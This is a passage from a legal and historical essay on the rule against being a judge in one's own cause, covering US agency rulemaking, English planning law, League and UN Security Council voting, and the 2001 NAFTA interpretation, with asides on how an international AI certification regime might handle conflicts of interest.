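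Tamm also reasoned that the two cases involved different kinds of facts. Dixon had prejudged what one school had done, whereas Pertschuk had expressed opinions on legislative facts, such as whether young children understand advertisements. Tamm thought such facts are so mixed up with prediction, risk assessment and policy that an official cannot discuss policy without taking a position on some of them.

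He also compared the commissioners with the legislators who had given them their power. If Congress had banned the advertisements itself, nobody could have disqualified a senator for campaigning against them. Congress had instead delegated the job to the FTC, and its statute required the agency to publish a proposed rule with reasons before hearing the other side. A commissioner therefore has to form a tentative view early. Tamm thought the best time to try out such views on the public was before a proposal, which was when Pertschuk had made his remarks.

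He still required rule-makers to keep an open mind, because a hearing is pointless if nothing said at it could make a difference. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a court may disqualify a commissioner from rulemaking only on a "clear and convincing showing" that the commissioner has "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding". The court found no such showing against Pertschuk. His speech had ended with a call to be open-minded about law and fact, and Tamm read the rest as discussion, "and perhaps advocacy", of a legal theory.

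### How far apart the two tests are

The *Cinderella* test depends on what an observer might conclude, but the closed-mind test requires proof of what the official actually thinks and proof that no argument could change it. Almost no challenger will be able to prove this unless the official carelessly reveals it.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who joined Tamm's opinion and added his own, thought the new test less unusual than it looked. Courts ask something similar of jurors, who may serve despite having an opinion about a case if they can put it aside and decide on the evidence. He also doubted that a rule-maker could begin with a blank mind. An agency would be abusing its power if it put an industry through a rulemaking without first believing that something needed correcting. Presidents also appoint regulators expecting them to want to enforce the law vigorously. If Leventhal is right about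 jurors, *Cinderella* is the more unusual of the two decisions, because it disqualifies an official for appearing to have made up his mind.

Judge George MacKinnon dissented from both the test and the result. He had sat on the *Cinderella* panel and objected to Tamm's claim that "we" had never intended that decision to cover rulemaking, because the panel had not considered the question. He agreed that commissioners may express views on policy, but he would have disqualified a commissioner whenever the challengers showed, on the balance of the evidence, that he could not take part fairly because of "substantial bias or prejudgment" on any critical fact. He compared the majority's test to a fence that was "horse high, pig tight and bull strong". He thought Pertschuk should be disqualified even under that test, because Pertschuk had already decided that the advertising was evil and had left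 open only what to do about it.

MacKinnon's best argument was that the FTC lacked Congress's protections against bias. Legislators may be biased, but voters can remove them, and one prejudiced member has little effect because there are 535 of them and a bill needs both houses and usually the President's signature. The FTC has five unelected members, and Congress had added hearings, cross-examination and court review to make up for the missing protections. MacKinnon thought the majority had created a "five man Federal Trade Congress" by giving the commissioners a legislator's freedom without the constraints.

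This is a serious objection to borrowing Tamm's standard for an international body. Setting a risk threshold is legislative in form, but a committee of a dozen states would be closer in size to the FTC than to Congress, and the people affected could not vote its members out.

Tamm also did not explain why his concern in *Cinderella* does not apply to rulemaking. If a public statement makes it harder for a commissioner to change his mind about one school, denouncing an industry on national television should make it at least as hard for him to change his mind about that industry. The better defence of his result is that bias does a different harm in rulemaking. The school had a right to have someone without a settled view weigh the evidence about its conduct. Kellogg shared its interest in the rule with every other advertiser, every broadcaster and millions of parents, and many of them may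 have wanted a chairman with Pertschuk's opinions.

Writing before the appeal, Rabkin had defended that position on democratic grounds. He conceded that Pertschuk had not behaved as a judge should in a pending trial, but he thought the public should judge commissioners on which problems they choose to pursue. Their speeches test public reaction and build support in Congress. If courts punished such speeches, commissioners could hide their opinions by inserting the word "alleged" here and there, which would make it easier for Congress to avoid holding them to account. He admitted that the line between rules and cases was blurred, since the FTC could have charged Kellogg alone and used the decision as a precedent for everyone else. He still thought prejudice was more worrying when officials direct it at one company, and he noted that a general rule provokes more political opposition because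 it affects more people at once.

Hogan took the other side in *FTC Rulemaking*, a 1981 law review comment, arguing that courts and Congress had been making rulemaking more like adjudication for years. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit itself had barred officials writing a rule from holding undisclosed talks with interested parties after publishing the proposal, a restriction traditionally applied to adjudication. She thought that if rule-makers must now justify their facts on a public record, a test that assumes they are free-ranging policymakers is out of date. She suggested fitting the standard to the facts and parties in each proceeding. This would suit borderline cases, such as a threshold that only three developers are near, but it would also give every interested party something to litigate.

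Later events support Rabkin more than Hogan. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the advertisers lost in the courts. But Pertschuk withdrew voluntarily soon after winning. Hogan reports that he feared his presence would help the rule's opponents in Congress. In May 1980 Congress took away the FTC's power to make rules against advertising merely because it was unfair. Justice Holmes had relied on this kind of political protection in the second Denver tax case. It worked for the advertisers because they were organised and had a legislature to complain to.

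### Rule-makers with money at stake

In June 1980 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished prejudgment from conflicts of interest in *Decisional Officials’ Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings*. The law professor Peter Strauss had prepared the underlying study, *Disqualifications of Decisional Officials in Rulemaking* (1980). Strauss treated it as settled that officials deciding formal cases must be nearly as impartial as judges, and asked what the law should require of officials doing other work. He considered an official's earlier opinions separately from conflicts of interest, though public debate had confused the two.

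ACUS's standard for prejudgment was at least as lenient as Tamm's in scope. It would disqualify officials only for having a closed mind about adjudicative facts, or about narrow factual questions that the agency had to settle on the evidence presented, and never for their opinions on policy. It was stricter than Tamm's in that disqualification was easier to prove, requiring a showing only on the balance of the evidence.

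It made no comparable allowance for financial interests. It recommended that officials withdraw from a rulemaking that might "distinctively" favour their own or their immediate family's finances, with an exception for trivial holdings. For a time, new officials should also normally stay out of proceedings that specifically affected a recent employer or client. The word "distinctively" serves much the same purpose as Jefferson's phrase about a member's private interests.

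Federal criminal law already had a similar approach. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials, including members of independent agencies such as the FTC, to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they know that they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest. Under the government's ethics regulations, particular matters include not only cases but also rules that focus on a discrete and identifiable class of people or companies, such as safety standards for trucks on interstate highways. They do not include broad policies that affect a large and diverse group. Congress did not apply the section to its own members.

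An American official who owned shares in Heron's developer could not lawfully help write a capability threshold for frontier models without an exemption or waiver, because the few companies that build such models are clearly an identifiable class. The closed-mind test, however, would probably not disqualify her even if she had spent the previous year giving speeches in favour of a threshold of 25 points.

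For adjudicators, the bar on financial interest comes from the Constitution. *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a case about Alabama's optometry board, involved both prejudgment and financial interest. The trial court objected that the board had prejudged the facts and that its members stood to gain personally, since nearly half of the state's optometrists worked for the corporations that the board was trying to drive out. The Supreme Court said that the trial court was arguably right on both points, but that the Court needed to decide only the second. It held that people with a substantial financial interest in a proceeding should not decide it.

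The difference between rules and cases is therefore much smaller for money than for opinions. Some difference remains, because Congress could repeal Section 208 but could not authorise the Alabama board to hear those charges. Like Jefferson's rule, Section 208 covers only personal finances, not a government's stake.

### Investigators who also judge

The FTC investigates companies, decides whether to charge them, hears the charges and writes the rules. Coke objected to the College of Physicians acting as judge, minister and party, and the FTC seems to fill at least two of those roles.

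The Supreme Court approved this kind of combination in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then notified him of a hearing on whether he had committed professional misconduct. He sued, arguing that the board had prejudged him by deciding to proceed. As MacKinnon recounts in his D.C. Circuit opinion, the Court presumed that board members could still judge the case fairly, and held that combining investigation and adjudication does not violate due process "without more". A decision to bring charges means only that there is enough evidence to justify a hearing. Judges make a similar decision when they issue an arrest warrant, and they may then preside at the trial.

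The Court left room for exceptions where special facts, such as a financial interest in the outcome, make the risk of unfairness "intolerably high". Read with *Gibson*, this answers part of Vermeule's argument that modern agencies share the College's conflict. American law lets an agency be both judge and minister in Coke's sense, but it does not let an agency judge cases when its members profit from convictions. The College combined both roles with a financial interest in convictions.

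Individuals also face limits. Leventhal discusses a 1962 decision in which his court halted a proceeding at the Securities and Exchange Commission because one commissioner had worked on the investigation as a staff member. The commission could both investigate and judge a case, provided that no commissioner judged a case he had helped investigate. An AI inspectorate could likewise bar whoever had run the tests on Heron from voting on whether it complied.

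Courts accept this combination of jobs mainly because an agency that investigates companies learns which rules are needed, and one that hears cases learns where its rules are unclear. Outside review can also correct an agency's mistakes, and the House of Lords relied heavily on it in *Alconbury* (2001), the leading English decision on the subject.

British ministers set national planning policy and could also take individual planning disputes away from the usual decision-makers and decide them personally. One dispute in *Alconbury* was over a developer's plan to turn a disused airfield into a distribution centre. The Ministry of Defence owned the land, so the government had a financial interest as well as a policy. Objectors relied on the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the lower court agreed that a minister could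 not both make the policy and apply it.

The Lords unanimously reversed that ruling, although the minister's own lawyers conceded that he was not an impartial tribunal. They held that it was enough that a court could review his decision afterwards. The court could quash it if he had misread the law, acted unfairly, ignored something relevant or reached an irrational result, but it could not substitute its own view of good planning. Lord Hoffmann thought the real question was whether the minister should count as a judge at all, not whether he was a judge in his own cause. In his view, deciding what the public interest requires was a job for someone answerable to Parliament. But he considered an independent fact-finder an important safeguard when the dispute was about what someone had done, such as whether a landowner had broken planning rules.

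Tamm and Hoffmann both gave policymakers more freedom than judges. For Tamm, this freedom depended on whether the agency was making a general rule, while Hoffmann would let a politician decide a single case if the decision was mostly one of policy. Hoffmann's approach would help a state that wanted to waive the ban on Heron because unregulated rivals were about to release similar models. However, it assumes that a legislature can dismiss the minister and a court can quash the minister's decision, and the states in an AI regime would have to create an equivalent of both.

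### Certification as judging

In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the US Supreme Court cited the maxim against the Attorney General in a dispute about an official act that looks nothing like a trial. Katia Gutierrez de Martinez and others had sued Dirk Lamagno, an American drug enforcement agent, over a car crash in Barranquilla, Colombia, alleging that he had been drunk. A federal prosecutor acting for the Attorney General certified that Lamagno had been doing his job at the time. Under a 1988 statute, this certificate made the United States the defendant in his place. But the United States was still immune from claims arising abroad, so the certificate would have ended the lawsuit before any court had considered whether the drive was part of his work.

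The justices decided by five to four that a court could review the certificate. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that certification usually costs the government money, because it takes over a liability that the employee would otherwise bear. Here it cost nothing and protected a colleague from liability, so officials had an overwhelming incentive to certify. She was unwilling to read an unclear statute as making their decision final in those circumstances. Even the Attorney General agreed that courts should be able to review her certificates.

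Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, thought the statute was clear. Upon certification, the United States "shall" become the defendant. The statute also let an employee go to court if the Attorney General refused to certify, but gave the injured person no matching right to challenge a certificate. Souter thought neither the maxim nor the usual presumption in favour of judicial review could override that text. The justices mainly disagreed about how to read one statute, so the case does not establish that the Constitution forbids unreviewable certificates.

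The Attorney General was settling a disputed fact about one man's conduct, and her answer would have defeated his opponents, although Vermeule is right that she was not a party in the ordinary sense. A state certifying that Heron raised volunteers' scores by less than 20 points would be doing the same kind of thing, whatever the treaty called it. The majority's remedy was modest, since it left the Attorney General the power to certify and let a court check the result.

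Ginsburg's point about cost suggests that, as a further safeguard, a treaty could make each state pay for harm caused by models it had wrongly certified. Its officials would then have a reason to be careful. If the harm fell mostly on people abroad and the state paid nothing, its officials would be in the position of the prosecutor who certified Lamagno.

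## The League Council and the UN Security Council: when an interested state must not vote

States on international councils often vote on matters in which they have an interest, and the rule against judging one's own case has rarely stopped them. The main exceptions concern disputes between states. An international court set out one exception for the League of Nations in 1925, and the founders of the United Nations wrote another into its Charter in 1945. Both apply only to parties to the dispute, not to states that merely stand to gain from the outcome.

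### The Mosul frontier

After the First World War, Britain and Turkey disagreed about the border between Turkey and British-controlled Iraq. Both wanted Mosul, an Ottoman province that British forces had occupied shortly after the armistice of October 1918. Valentin Jeutner, a lawyer at Lund University, recounts the dispute in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019). Article 3 of the Treaty of Lausanne gave the two governments nine months to agree on a border. If they failed, the dispute would go to the Council of the League, a small body of great powers and elected members.

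They did fail, and the Council was unsure what the treaty allowed it to do. In September 1925 it asked for advice from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. According to the letters printed in the Court's *Advisory Opinion No. 12*, the Council asked whether its decision would be an arbitral award, a recommendation or "a simple mediation", whether the decision had to be unanimous, and whether the interested parties could vote. Turkey maintained that no final settlement was possible without its consent, and Britain disagreed.

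The Permanent Court of International Justice replied in November 1925 in *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2*. It first considered the nature of the decision and held that the Council could settle the border definitively. The Court reasoned that the Council would be only a mediator if either party could block the result, and thought that role incompatible with the text of Article 3.

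The Court then held that the Council must be unanimous. This was already the general rule under Article 5 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. The Court thought the Council's decisions would lack authority without unanimous support. It found it hard to imagine the Council adopting resolutions on world peace against the will of a minority that would bear most of the consequences.

These two answers were in tension, because requiring complete unanimity would have given Turkey the veto that the Court had just denied it. The Court resolved this by allowing Britain and Turkey to vote but not counting their votes when determining whether the decision was unanimous. It borrowed this method from Article 15 of the Covenant, under which the Council could issue a report on a dispute. If every member except the parties agreed to the report, the League's members promised not to go to war with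 a party that complied with it. The Court extended the method to Mosul and supported it with the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

The Council voted in December on whether to adopt the opinion. According to the Spectator's unsympathetic report, *Turning from The Hague Court to the League itself* (1925), the Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, objected that the Council's members were only diplomats or politicians, who ought to defend their own countries instead of judging others. The British delegate did not vote. Munir Bey "ostentatiously" did, presumably against, and the magazine still called the result unanimous. If so, the Council used the Court's method of counting to decide whether to accept that method, which supports Waldron's point that whoever has the last word also rules on their own authority.

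For most other business, an interested state's vote counted in full. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a survey of voting in the Security Council, reprints a 1945 statement on the League's practice by four of the governments that founded the UN. According to the statement, most disputes had reached the League Council under Article 11 of the Covenant, not Article 15, and under Article 11 the Council always counted the parties' votes towards unanimity. Whether the maxim applied therefore depended on which article a complaint came under. Jeutner notes that the Council did not follow the Mosul reasoning when Japan invaded China in 1931.

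### Whether the maxim suited the League Council

Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the period, praised the opinion as a "bold piece of judicial legislation". He admitted that the Court had departed from the letter of the Covenant, but admired its determination to make the Covenant serve its purpose.

Jeutner accepts the description but disagrees with the praise, mainly because, he argues, Turkey never agreed to give up its veto. In January 1923 Lord Curzon, the British negotiator, had told the Turkish delegation that a League decision would have to be unanimous and so would need Turkey's consent. He later assured them that the League would be used "in the manner originally proposed". The negotiators did not discuss consent again, and the Court inferred that they had not attached much importance to it. Jeutner concludes instead that Curzon's promise still stood because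 nobody had withdrawn it. He also argues that Article 15 was a poor precedent for a binding decision about territory because it led only to recommendations.

He also thinks the maxim had no place in the argument. It exists to keep judges impartial, and the Court had itself described the Council as political representatives dealing with a political dispute. If the maxim applied to politics, he argues, nobody could count the votes of states affected by a measure. He finds it especially absurd that this Court invoked the maxim, because four of its ten judges came from countries that had recently fought alongside Turkey's enemies or helped them.

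The objection about consent is the strongest of these. A state that accepts a procedure because it has a veto has good reason to complain when a court later removes the veto, and the maxim is no substitute for its consent. His argument about politics is less convincing, because it depends on what kind of body the Council was rather than on what it was deciding. The Council was fixing one border between two identified states, using evidence about one province, which is adjudication even when diplomats do it. The Court excluded only the two parties, so its reasoning does not imply that every affected state must lose its vote on general policy.

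Munir Bey's complaint is harder to answer. The Court removed the most obvious bias by excluding two votes, but each remaining government still had allies and interests of its own, so the Council was no better suited to judging than before.

A veto can be worth as much as a favourable judgment to a state that is content with things as they are. One might say that a party with a veto is not really a judge in its own case, because it can only prevent a decision. Littleton's lord of the manor could award himself a hundred pounds, whereas Turkey could not have awarded itself Mosul under a unanimity rule. But British troops already held Mosul, so deadlock would have helped Britain. It would also help Heron's home state if an international body had to vote before anyone could stop the model's release.

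### The bargain of 1945

The UN's founders gave the main responsibility for peace to the Security Council, which had eleven members at first and now has fifteen. China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a decision on anything but procedure originally needed seven votes and now needs nine, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which gives each of them a veto.

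Under an exception at the end of Article 27(3), "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI and under a related provision on settling local disputes through regional bodies. Chapter VI covers peaceful settlement. It lets the Council investigate a dispute, recommend a method for resolving it, such as going to court, or recommend terms. Chapter VII covers threats to the peace and acts of aggression, and lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force. Parties have no duty to abstain under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of aggression may veto sanctions against itself.

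Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had agreed on this formula at Yalta in February 1945. Many smaller countries challenged it that spring at the San Francisco conference, where the Charter was completed. According to *The Yalta Voting Formula* (1945), the debate became so heated that people called the committee's meeting room the "Madison Square Garden" of San Francisco, after the New York boxing venue.

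The four governments sponsoring the conference (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) defended the formula in a joint statement. They wrote that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but that anything beyond discussion might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. Even an investigation could make a conflict worse, they argued, and the Council might have to back up any settlement it recommended. They therefore wanted the veto to apply to every step after discussion, though parties to a dispute would abstain.

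The four governments also argued that the veto was not a new right, since the League Council's permanent members had always had one. The Security Council's other members would have no individual veto, which the governments thought would make it harder to obstruct than the League Council had been. They added that the five permanent members could not act alone, since they needed at least two more votes. The governments' main reason was that the permanent members would do the fighting and could not be expected, "in the present condition of the world", to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had opposed.

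These are all arguments for the veto. The governments called the abstention rule an "important proviso" but gave no reason for it, and they did not mention the maxim or describe peaceful settlement as quasi-judicial. International lawyers did connect the rule to these ideas, and White quotes two of them in *The Security Council and Impartiality in the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes*. Wilfred Jenks wrote in 1945 that parties must abstain while the Council performs its "quasi-judicial function" of promoting settlement, as distinct from its political function of maintaining peace and security. A year later, Ben Wortley traced the rule to natural justice, under which a party may not judge its own cause.

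In private, several American delegates doubted that the formula was defensible. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* record their discussion of a draft of the joint statement on 26 May 1945. Leo Pasvolsky, who had negotiated the draft, told them that the possible voting rules were unanimity, a simple majority, or a qualified majority that protected the great powers. He said that, as a matter of practical politics, the only alternative to the qualified majority was full unanimity, which would paralyse the organisation.

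Senator Arthur Vandenberg replied that he accepted the Yalta formula only because he was forced to. He asked why the veto had to cover investigations and was told that the other sponsors and France had already answered that. Nelson Rockefeller thought it impossible to justify a unanimity rule for peaceful settlement. Harold Stassen was willing to agree to something he did not believe in, but not to say he believed in it. John Foster Dulles suggested explaining what the formula meant without defending it. Vandenberg wanted to tell the other delegations what he saw as the real reason for supporting it, that Roosevelt had given his word. Secretary of State Edward Stettinius said the Soviet government would regard any change as a breach of faith.

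These doubts were about the scope of the veto, and nobody at the meeting objected to making parties abstain. The minutes therefore suggest that the veto's scope was determined by power and prior commitments. They provide less evidence of why the great powers accepted any limit on it.

### How members avoided abstaining

A Security Council member must abstain only if the decision is substantive rather than procedural, it falls under Chapter VI or the provision on regional settlement, there is a dispute, and the member is a party to that dispute. A state that wants to vote needs to deny only one of these conditions.

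The Council faced the problem within weeks of its first meeting. In February 1946 it discussed a Soviet complaint about British troops in Greece. When the Dutch delegate asked whether the parties could vote, the Australian delegate, who was presiding, replied that the Council had not declared the matter a dispute. Everyone voted on the first proposal, and it failed. The Soviet delegate then announced that he would vote against the next one, which found that the troops did not threaten peace. Other members objected that neither he nor the British delegate had the right to vote. The Council avoided the question by dropping the proposal and accepting its president's summary of the discussion.

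Later that month Syria and Lebanon complained about French and British troops on their territory. France and Britain denied that there was a dispute. Some members wanted to treat the existence of a dispute as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply, because otherwise a permanent member could escape its duty to abstain by voting that no dispute existed. A permanent member answered that nobody could decide whether there was a dispute without examining its substance, so the veto did apply. The Council chose to proceed, in the president's words, "without taking any formal decision" about the voting rules, and France and Britain abstained voluntarily. The resolution still failed because the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the dispute, vetoed it.

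Serdiuk (2026), in *Nemo Judex in Re Sua and the "Standing Mandate" Procedure*, lists several other states that abstained in the Council's first fifteen years. Britain abstained in 1947 on resolutions about the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged its warships off Albania, and eleven times that year in a dispute with Egypt. India and Pakistan abstained on resolutions about their own conflict while they served on the Council in the early 1950s. Egypt cited Article 27(3) when it abstained on a Palestine resolution in 1950. Argentina did the same in 1960, after Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, a fugitive Nazi official, on its territory.

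In the Corfu Channel dispute, too, whether Britain voted depended on how the decision was classified. In February 1947 the Council considered appointing a sub-committee to examine the evidence. The British delegate asked whether he could vote, and the president told him that creating a sub-committee did not fall under Chapter VI, so he voted for it. A few weeks later he abstained on resolutions about the substance of the dispute. The distinction is less clear than the president's answer implied, because choosing who examines the evidence can influence the result.

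Security Council members argued about the maxim most openly in 1951, after Israel complained that Egypt was restricting shipping through the Suez Canal. Egypt, which did not have a seat at the time, pointed out that five members (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States) had sent it similar complaints. It argued that they had a direct interest in the dispute and must abstain, because no state should be both judge and party. The five replied that the only parties were Egypt and Israel. They rejected the comparison with a court and said that Council members would inevitably have interests in the disputes they considered.

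They added that Egypt's reading would paralyse the Council. Without those five votes, only six of the eleven members could have voted, one fewer than a decision required. Their argument is close to the rule of necessity. Egypt answered that inconvenience could not override the principle, and proposed referring the question to the International Court of Justice. No member sponsored the request, so the Council never voted on it. All five states voted for the resolution.

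Egypt was right that the five members had an interest, but Article 27(3) requires only parties to a dispute to abstain. The drafters had limited that duty to what Vermeule treats as the core case, in which the judge is a named party. Egypt was asking for the wider rule that disqualifies an English judge who owns shares in a litigant. In a council of eleven governments, most of them trading nations, that rule would often have left too few members able to vote.

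Permanent members can also avoid the duty to abstain by vetoing a finding that they are parties to a dispute. Andreas Paulus, an international lawyer commenting on Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter*, explains that the Council decides whether Article 27(3) applies and that in UN practice the veto covers this decision. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that a vote cast in breach of the duty was illegal and should not be counted, but White observes that no president or majority has sustained a challenge on that basis. A standard guide to the Council's procedure, which White quotes, concludes that abstention is legally obligatory but that each state has in practice decided for itself whether to abstain.

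Article 27(3) applies the rule against judging one's own case to the parties to a dispute, but in practice a permanent member can judge for itself whether it is a party. White thinks the League did better. Under Article 15 of the Covenant, a great power could not stop the League Council from reporting against it, and League members imposed sanctions on Italy, a great power on the Council, when it attacked Abyssinia in 1935.

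### The argument over Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted Resolution 76/262. The resolution requires the Assembly to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. By Serdiuk's count, permanent members have accounted for their vetoes in these debates seventeen times.

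The war also revived interest in Article 27(3). Austria, Italy and Liechtenstein raised it in a Security Council debate in 2023. Spain, Norway, Mexico and Belgium later suggested linking it to the Assembly's new debates. In the Pact for the Future, agreed at a UN summit in 2024, member states affirmed that the Council must comply with all the Charter's rules on decision-making, including this one. A year later Slovenia proposed asking the International Court of Justice how to interpret the duty to abstain and which vetoes it might invalidate.

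Serdiuk supports that request, though he warns that the judges might confirm the veto's supremacy. He also wants the Assembly to state, in a non-binding resolution, whether a permanent member is a party to a dispute. This would help with the weakest part of the present arrangement, because somebody other than the accused state would at least give an opinion. He acknowledges that Resolution 76/262 does not let the Assembly take away a vote. He reports that India, Colombia and others have proposed going further by letting the Assembly override a veto, in some versions by a two-thirds majority.

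Even a clear ruling from the judges might not have prevented Russia's veto. Serdiuk concedes that a war of aggression is graver than a legal dispute, and states that want the Council to act against an aggressor normally turn to Chapter VII, where a party may vote. They could use Chapter VI instead, but the Council could then only make recommendations. Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote the Opinio Juris post during Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, thought this made the duty to abstain "essentially worthless", because a state loses so little by abstaining on a recommendation. Paulus replied that permanent members had vetoed many non-binding resolutions, so they evidently did care about them. Both points can be true. States dislike public condemnation, but the Charter requires them to abstain only when the Council can do no more than condemn or advise them.

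In the Mosul case, the Court excluded the parties' votes because the Council's decision would be binding, and a binding decision would be meaningless if a party could block it. The UN Charter instead requires a permanent member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommendations for settling it, but lets that member vote on binding decisions.

The best defence of this arrangement is that Chapter VII is for stopping wars, not judging who is right. Letting a majority order action against a nuclear power might start a far larger war, and the states that would have to fight it have reason to insist on consenting first. The League's experience with Italy gives this some support, since the sanctions did not save Abyssinia. But this argument is about the use of force, and it does not explain why an accused state should vote on whether it has committed aggression.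 That finding is also a decision under Chapter VII, but the Council could make it without sending troops. The drafters could have made parties abstain on the finding and let them vote on the response.

The great powers could have written the Charter without a duty to abstain, so principle probably explains why Article 27(3) contains one. Their refusal to be bound better explains the duty's limits.

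### General laws made by the Security Council

The Council has also used Chapter VII to make rules for every country. White describes it as applying international law under Chapter VI and making law under Chapter VII, at least for a particular situation. Resolution 1373 raised the serious question of whether it may legislate more generally. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution set no end date and did not name a dispute or a guilty state.

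Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. It required all states to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control the materials used to make them. The Council adopted both resolutions unanimously. No member had to abstain, because the Council was acting under Chapter VII and because a general rule does not settle a dispute between particular parties.

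Few states objected to Resolution 1373 at the time. Resolution 1540 met more resistance in the public debate before the vote. India, which was not on the Council, objected to fifteen states making law for everyone else. States normally make such law by treaty, which a state can refuse to join. Pakistan, then an elected member, raised the problem of interest directly. It argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states held vetoes was not suited to overseeing the spread of nuclear weapons, though it voted for the resolution in the end.

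Its objection had some force. The five permanent members had to obey Resolution 1540 like everyone else, but the new duties concerned private groups and did not touch their own arsenals. They were a little like legislators without carriages voting for a carriage tax. (The treaties that deal with those arsenals have their own voting rules.)

Letting interested states vote on these resolutions is still easier to defend than letting Russia vote on its own invasion. Every state has an interest in how the world deals with terrorism, so a duty to abstain would have disqualified the whole Council. Also, none of the resolutions was a finding of wrongdoing against a particular state. The Charter lets interested states vote on such resolutions, which fits the distinction between rule-setting and adjudication, but this is partly an accident, because the same chapter also lets a state vote on sanctions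 against itself.

However, the protections that usually justify letting interested lawmakers vote were largely missing. More than 170 member states had no vote on Resolution 1540 and no power to remove those that did. If the five nuclear powers had abstained, that would have resolved Pakistan's complaint, and the ten elected members could still have passed the resolution. It would not have resolved India's complaint, because India would still have had no vote.

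## The 2001 NAFTA interpretation: states changing a rule during a case against them

In July 2001, Canada was in roughly the position of a defendant helping to change the rule its case depended on. An arbitral tribunal had ruled that Canada had mistreated an American lumber company, and the tribunal was about to work out the damages. Canada, Mexico and the United States then jointly issued a narrower reading of the NAFTA article on which the company had won. None of the states that voted for Resolution 1540 was the defendant in a lawsuit that the resolution could decide.

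### Who could interpret the treaty

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was in force from 1994 until a successor replaced it in 2020. Chapter 11 let an investor from one of the three member countries sue the government of another before a panel of arbitrators. The panel's award bound only the two sides in that dispute.

The governments kept a power to interpret the treaty themselves through the Free Trade Commission, which consisted of one cabinet minister from each country. Article 1131(2) made the Commission's interpretations binding on Chapter 11 tribunals. The ministers could not amend the treaty on their own, because Article 2202 required each country to approve any amendment through its domestic legal procedures.

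Kaufmann-Kohler (2011), in *Interpretive Powers of the Free Trade Commission and the Rule of Law*, points out that arrangements like this are common. Three-quarters of the World Trade Organization's members can adopt a binding interpretation of its agreements. They had never done so when she wrote, and she suggests this may be because so many states are involved. The NAFTA Commission needed only three ministers to agree.

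### The finding against Canada

The company, Pope & Talbot, had three sawmills in British Columbia and exported lumber under Canadian quotas. The three arbitrators, Dervaird, Greenberg and Belman (2002), summarised their earlier findings in *Award in Respect of Damages*. They had found that after the company brought a claim against Canada, the officials who ran the quotas demanded large numbers of documents for policy reasons that did not exist, threatened to cut or end its quotas, misrepresented its conduct to their minister and even suggested a criminal investigation.

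On 10 April 2001 the arbitrators held that this treatment breached Article 1105, which requires treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". They admitted that, read literally, this wording makes fairness part of what international law already requires, but they held that it was an additional duty. One of their reasons was that the NAFTA countries had promised fair treatment as a separate right in treaties with other states. Another NAFTA article entitled investors to treatment as good as any other country's investors received, so they would have had that right even under a narrow reading of Article 1105.

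All three governments had argued for the narrow reading in late 2000, according to *Post-Hearing Submission of Respondent United States of America on Article 1105(1)* (Clodfelter, Legum and colleagues, 2002), a brief in a later case. They held that Article 1105 guaranteed only the minimum treatment that customary international law requires for foreigners. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Canada took its version of the minimum from *Neer*, a 1926 decision under which a government breached it only by committing something like an outrage, acting in bad faith or wilfully neglecting its duty.

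On 31 July 2001 the ministers signed the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions*. They stated that Article 1105 requires the minimum standard of treatment under customary international law, and that "fair and equitable treatment" requires nothing beyond it. They said this clarified and reaffirmed the treaty's meaning, and they mentioned no company or case.

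Kaufmann-Kohler attributes the interpretation to several awards that had read Article 1105 broadly, including one against Mexico. Clodfelter and colleagues, who were lawyers for the US government, wrote that the governments had issued the interpretation "largely to address" the Pope & Talbot tribunal's failure to heed what they had already told it.

The ministers for Mexico and the United States were not neutral either, because their governments were also defending Chapter 11 claims. Kaufmann-Kohler lists six cases pending at the time: three against the United States, two against Canada and one against Mexico.

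### How the arbitrators avoided the question

Canada sent the interpretation to the arbitrators ten days later, without comment. They wrote back asking whether it should change their result. In September they observed that, if the Commission had meant to affect this case, Canada was acting "both as disputing party and as a member of a reviewing body". They asked who had first raised Article 1105 with the Commission, and whether the ministers knew that Canada would rely on the interpretation in this case. In October they suggested that the maxim against judging one's own case was a rule of international law, and asked whether they could properly apply the interpretation to a finding they had already made against Canada.

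Dervaird and colleagues never answered that question in the award of 31 May 2002. They first rejected Canada's argument that a tribunal must accept whatever the Commission calls an interpretation. Their job was to decide the case under the treaty, which distinguished interpreting from amending, so they had to consider for themselves which the ministers had done.

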